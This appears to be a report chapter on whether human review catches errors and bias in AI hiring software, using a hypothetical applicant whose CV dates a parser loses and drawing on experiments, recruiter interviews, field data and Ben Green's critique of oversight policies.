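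Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar ones in bias training. Participants who took it first selected candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes about 13% more often. The result is promising but weak, because none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Participants' scores did not predict their choices, so taking the test may simply have reminded them to think about bias.

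Wilson and colleagues did not test extraction errors, and their materials could not have reproduced Lind's because they had removed employment dates from the CVs, after people in an earlier check used the dates to judge the candidates' quality. A lost date might be harder to challenge than a recommendation, since "3 years" looks like a fact rather than an opinion. But a recruiter who doubts the three years can check the CV, whereas participants in the Washington experiment had nothing on the screen that could settle which of two equally good candidates to choose.

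### Professionals in Italy and Germany

Human-resources and banking professionals followed software much less closely in an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of an investment to return to a lender. They used the results to train software that predicted who would do well. Then 1,411 professionals chose one person to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these people. Their pay depended on how well one of their choices had done.

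One group decided without the software's grades. A second saw grades from a "fair" version of the software, which ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" version, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this version might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one. When deciding alone, professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair version, they no longer favoured women but still showed bias over nationality. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians.

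Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when the software put one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the software, and those who had its advice earned no more than those without it.

The two findings are compatible. Moving from 50% to 55% changes one choice in 20, so any one reviewer would look independent. But if software influences thousands of choices in the same direction, the total effect on women or Italians can be large.

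People in the Washington experiment followed the software much more closely than the professionals did. The professionals had stated their preferences before seeing any advice, which may have anchored them, much as recording a provisional answer does. The applicants they assessed also differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave them their own reasons to prefer one over another. Experience may have helped too, although hiring experience made no clear difference in the Washington data. The studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

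### Recruiters who feel in control

People may also underestimate how much software shapes their decisions. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States for about an hour each between September and December 2025, then analysed the transcripts for common themes. All of them used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in hiring. The researchers recruited 19 of them by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views on the subject.

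Most recruiters insisted that they made the decisions themselves. But many had delegated earlier work to AI, including writing job criteria, interview questions and candidate summaries. Surati and colleagues therefore call AI an "invisible architect". One recruiter moved candidates to interview "almost blindly" once an AI agent had approved them, yet felt in control because the agent followed her instructions. Another saw no need to double-check the candidates her screening tool had filtered out. A third sent hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said the managers very rarely opened the transcripts. A recruiter who judges Lind from her parsed profile loses control in the same way.

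The interviews also suggest that recruiters are losing skills they would need to catch such errors. One participant compared reading CVs by hand to reading a book and did not want to do it. A junior recruiter worried about becoming unable to work without ChatGPT. A director described a team that had scored candidates using an AI-written guide, where nobody noticed that one item did not belong, partly because it was seventh on the list. Other recruiters had learned new skills, such as writing spreadsheet formulas. These are recruiters' accounts of themselves and their colleagues, and the researchers did not test anyone's ability before and after using AI.

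Surati and colleagues report that the efficiency gains were marginal overall. One participant said AI saved 60% of the day, but others spent the time they saved writing instructions, repairing poor output and checking whether applicants were real. One said nobody's placement numbers had risen sharply. If that is typical, employers cannot count on AI to free up enough time for careful review.

### Field data from Jobindex

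Kaya and Bogers found more disagreement, with better results, at Jobindex, a Danish job portal and recruitment agency where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can check the list or skip it, then search the database themselves. Between April 2023 and July 2025 they skipped it for 21,695 of 58,765 vacancies, or 37%.

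The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a lower ratio means recruiters were less likely to contact women. If recruiters had contacted only the candidates at the top of the software's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when they skipped the list and 0.85 when they checked the list and then searched for more candidates. In the vacancies where they did both, the ratio was 0.79 among candidates they picked from the list and 0.88 among those they found afterwards.

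This is encouraging evidence for human review, but recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry or the difficulty of the job, so differences between vacancies could explain some of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. The ratio also measures only gender balance. Jobindex does not know which candidates employers hired, so the data cannot show whether the recruiters chose better people than the software did.

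The same data give a reason to worry about parsing errors. For each vacancy, recruiters saw short summaries of about 106 candidates on average but opened only about 24 for more detail, passing over more than three-quarters on the summary alone. If a summary left out one of Lind's jobs, most recruiters would never open the page that could show the missing job.

Older field data show that disagreement can also make hiring worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service-sector firms that used job tests. Managers who made more exceptions to the test results tended to make worse hires. In research on such tests described by Human Resources Online, managers sometimes hired a candidate rated yellow while candidates rated green were available. The greens who were later hired for other openings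 stayed about 8% longer than the yellow.

These managers had the test results and preferred their own judgement. A recruiter who overrides a filter after reading Lind's CV is instead acting on new evidence, because the CV shows three years of work that were missing from the filter's data. Employers should record whether an override rests on new evidence or on a different opinion of the same evidence, because an override based on new evidence is much more likely to improve the decision.

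### Twenty hours for 400 applications

Reading 400 applications for three minutes each takes

400 × 3 = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours

or half of one recruiter's working week. Recruiters appear to spend much less. In 2018 the American careers site Ladders reported an eye-tracking study in which recruiters' first look at a CV lasted 7.4 seconds on average. This was a company's own small study of first impressions, and recruiters presumably spend longer on candidates who pass. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate, which they considered realistic.

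| Time per application | Time for 400 | What a recruiter could plausibly do |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 seconds | 49 minutes | Look at the latest job title and employer |
| 1 minute | 6 hours 40 minutes | Skim the CV or the profile, but hardly both |
| 3 minutes | 20 hours | Read the CV and compare the main dates with the record |

A recruiter who spent 7.4 seconds on each application would have no time to find evidence that the software was wrong, so missing Lind's lost dates would not necessarily show bias towards it.

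*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Each position received 2,404 applications on average, which would take about 120 hours to read at three minutes each. The software did not recommend 41.8% of applicants, and the researchers say a hiring manager was unlikely to consider them further.

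If software rejected the same share of 400 applicants, it would reject 167 people and save the recruiter 8 hours 21 minutes, which is exactly the time it would take to read those 167 applications. An employer therefore cannot claim both this saving and a human review of everyone the software rejected.

Pymetrics scored people on online games, so these figures don't measure parsing errors, but they show what can happen when many employers rely on one vendor. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than chance would produce. A popular parser could have a similar effect. If ten employers use the parser that loses Lind's dates, and all of them filter CVs before reading them, applying more widely will not help her.

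### The argument that a person will catch the error

Many employers assume that human review protects applicants from the software's mistakes. For that to be true in Lind's case, six things have to happen:

1. The error is visible to a reviewer.
2. Someone looks at her application.
3. That person has time to examine it.
4. The person recognises the error.
5. The person may act on it.
6. The person acts fairly.

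Whether a reviewer can see an error depends on what the screen shows. Lind's lost dates are easy to spot beside her CV but almost impossible to spot in a profile that shows only a total. Some errors stay hidden whatever the screen shows. The bias in the Washington experiment, for example, could not be detected from any single vacancy.

The second premise is weakest for applicants whom software has already rejected. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Resume Builder in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review, but the ICO's findings suggest that employers sometimes count a click as a review. The size of the pool also matters. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on smaller pools, in which people ranked in the bottom half made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time, so somebody must have been reading their applications.

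Time follows the same pattern. At three minutes per applicant, an employer needs a manageable two hours to review 40 applicants for a vacancy, but three full working weeks to review 2,400.

Recognising the error is hard, as the data-entry experiments showed for people who compared two versions by eye. Green cites research in which training reduced some aspects of automation bias but did not eliminate it, even when people were explicitly told to verify the system's output.

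Recruiters usually have permission to override software, but that may not be enough to make them do it. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study, who said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A recruiter who finds Lind's missing dates after the shortlist is full might feel that reopening it goes against the employer's interests.

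The evidence on fairness is mixed. Recruiters at Jobindex contacted a more balanced group than the software would have. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Germans and Italians said they preferred applicants of their own nationality, and these preferences influenced their choices just as much with the software's advice as without it.

All six steps have to succeed, so their probabilities multiply, where each is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose the chances are 80%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%. Then

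0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.18

so human review would rescue fewer than one in five people in Lind's position, although no step is less likely than a coin toss. These numbers are invented, but they show where effort pays. If someone looked at every application, the figure would double to 36%, provided the extra reading did not leave less time for each. Making reviewers perfect at recognising errors would raise it only to 23%.

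### Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued that governments were relying on such assumptions without testing them. He surveyed 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, some stressed that officials could use their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green found two flaws in all three approaches.

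People cannot reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, typically in ways that increased detention and racial disparities.

Green also sees a contradiction in the task. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong, which is harder than making a prediction.

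The second flaw is that oversight makes bad software look safe. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it, and blame that person when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he acknowledged elsewhere that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose the system should have been held responsible. This objection would hold even if reviewers were perfect, because an accurate algorithm can still be unjust.

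Green wrote about governments but says that much of the analysis applies elsewhere. For parsed CVs, the first flaw is a greater problem in the decision review than in the record check. A recruiter who doubts Lind's match score has to predict her performance better than the software does, but can check her dates by reading her CV. Parsers are popular because they are fast, not because their output is more accurate than the CV. The second flaw affects both tasks. An employer might keep using a parser for years even though it fails on columns, because a recruiter is supposed to check its output.

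The Jobindex results, which come from ordinary hiring work, are the best evidence against Green's pessimism about reviewers. Kaya and Bogers conclude from them that human oversight can reduce algorithmic bias. But these recruiters could also ignore the software's suggestions and search for candidates themselves, and the searches they ran after checking the list produced the most balanced group. A recruiter who can only click "confirm" or "override" has much less scope to improve the result. Colorado has also addressed one of Green's complaints by defining meaningful human review in detail, although this does not show that such review works.

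Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than abolishing human review. An agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval.

Gaudeul and colleagues want employers to monitor overrides and the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions instead of relying on individual reviewers. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. In the UK, the ICO expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) describes the regulator's findings as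 a strong signal that enforcement may follow where employers fall short. A monthly review of bias by race or sex could still miss Lind's problem, so an employer that uses a parser should also compare rejection rates for one-column and two-column CVs.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* outlines an experiment that could supply the evidence Green asks for. The experiment compares people working alone with people who see the AI's prediction, with and without a rationale linked to evidence, and checks whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups than for others. An employer could adapt this to parsing by giving recruiters old applications from people it knows were qualified, all with two-column CVs. Suppose recruiters who see only the CVs invite 70 of 100 to interview, and those who see the parsed profile with the CV one click away invite 50. Adding the parser would then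 have led to 20 fewer qualified people being interviewed, even though a person reviewed the applications in both cases.

Green's proposal would make the employer run such a test before using the parser and drop the arrangement if it failed. His second stage is harder to apply here, because a private company does not have to ask the public for approval. The manager who bought the parser to save time would normally judge the results, and has a reason to accept them. Someone else, such as an outside auditor, would need to see the results and have the power to stop the parser from sending data to the filter.
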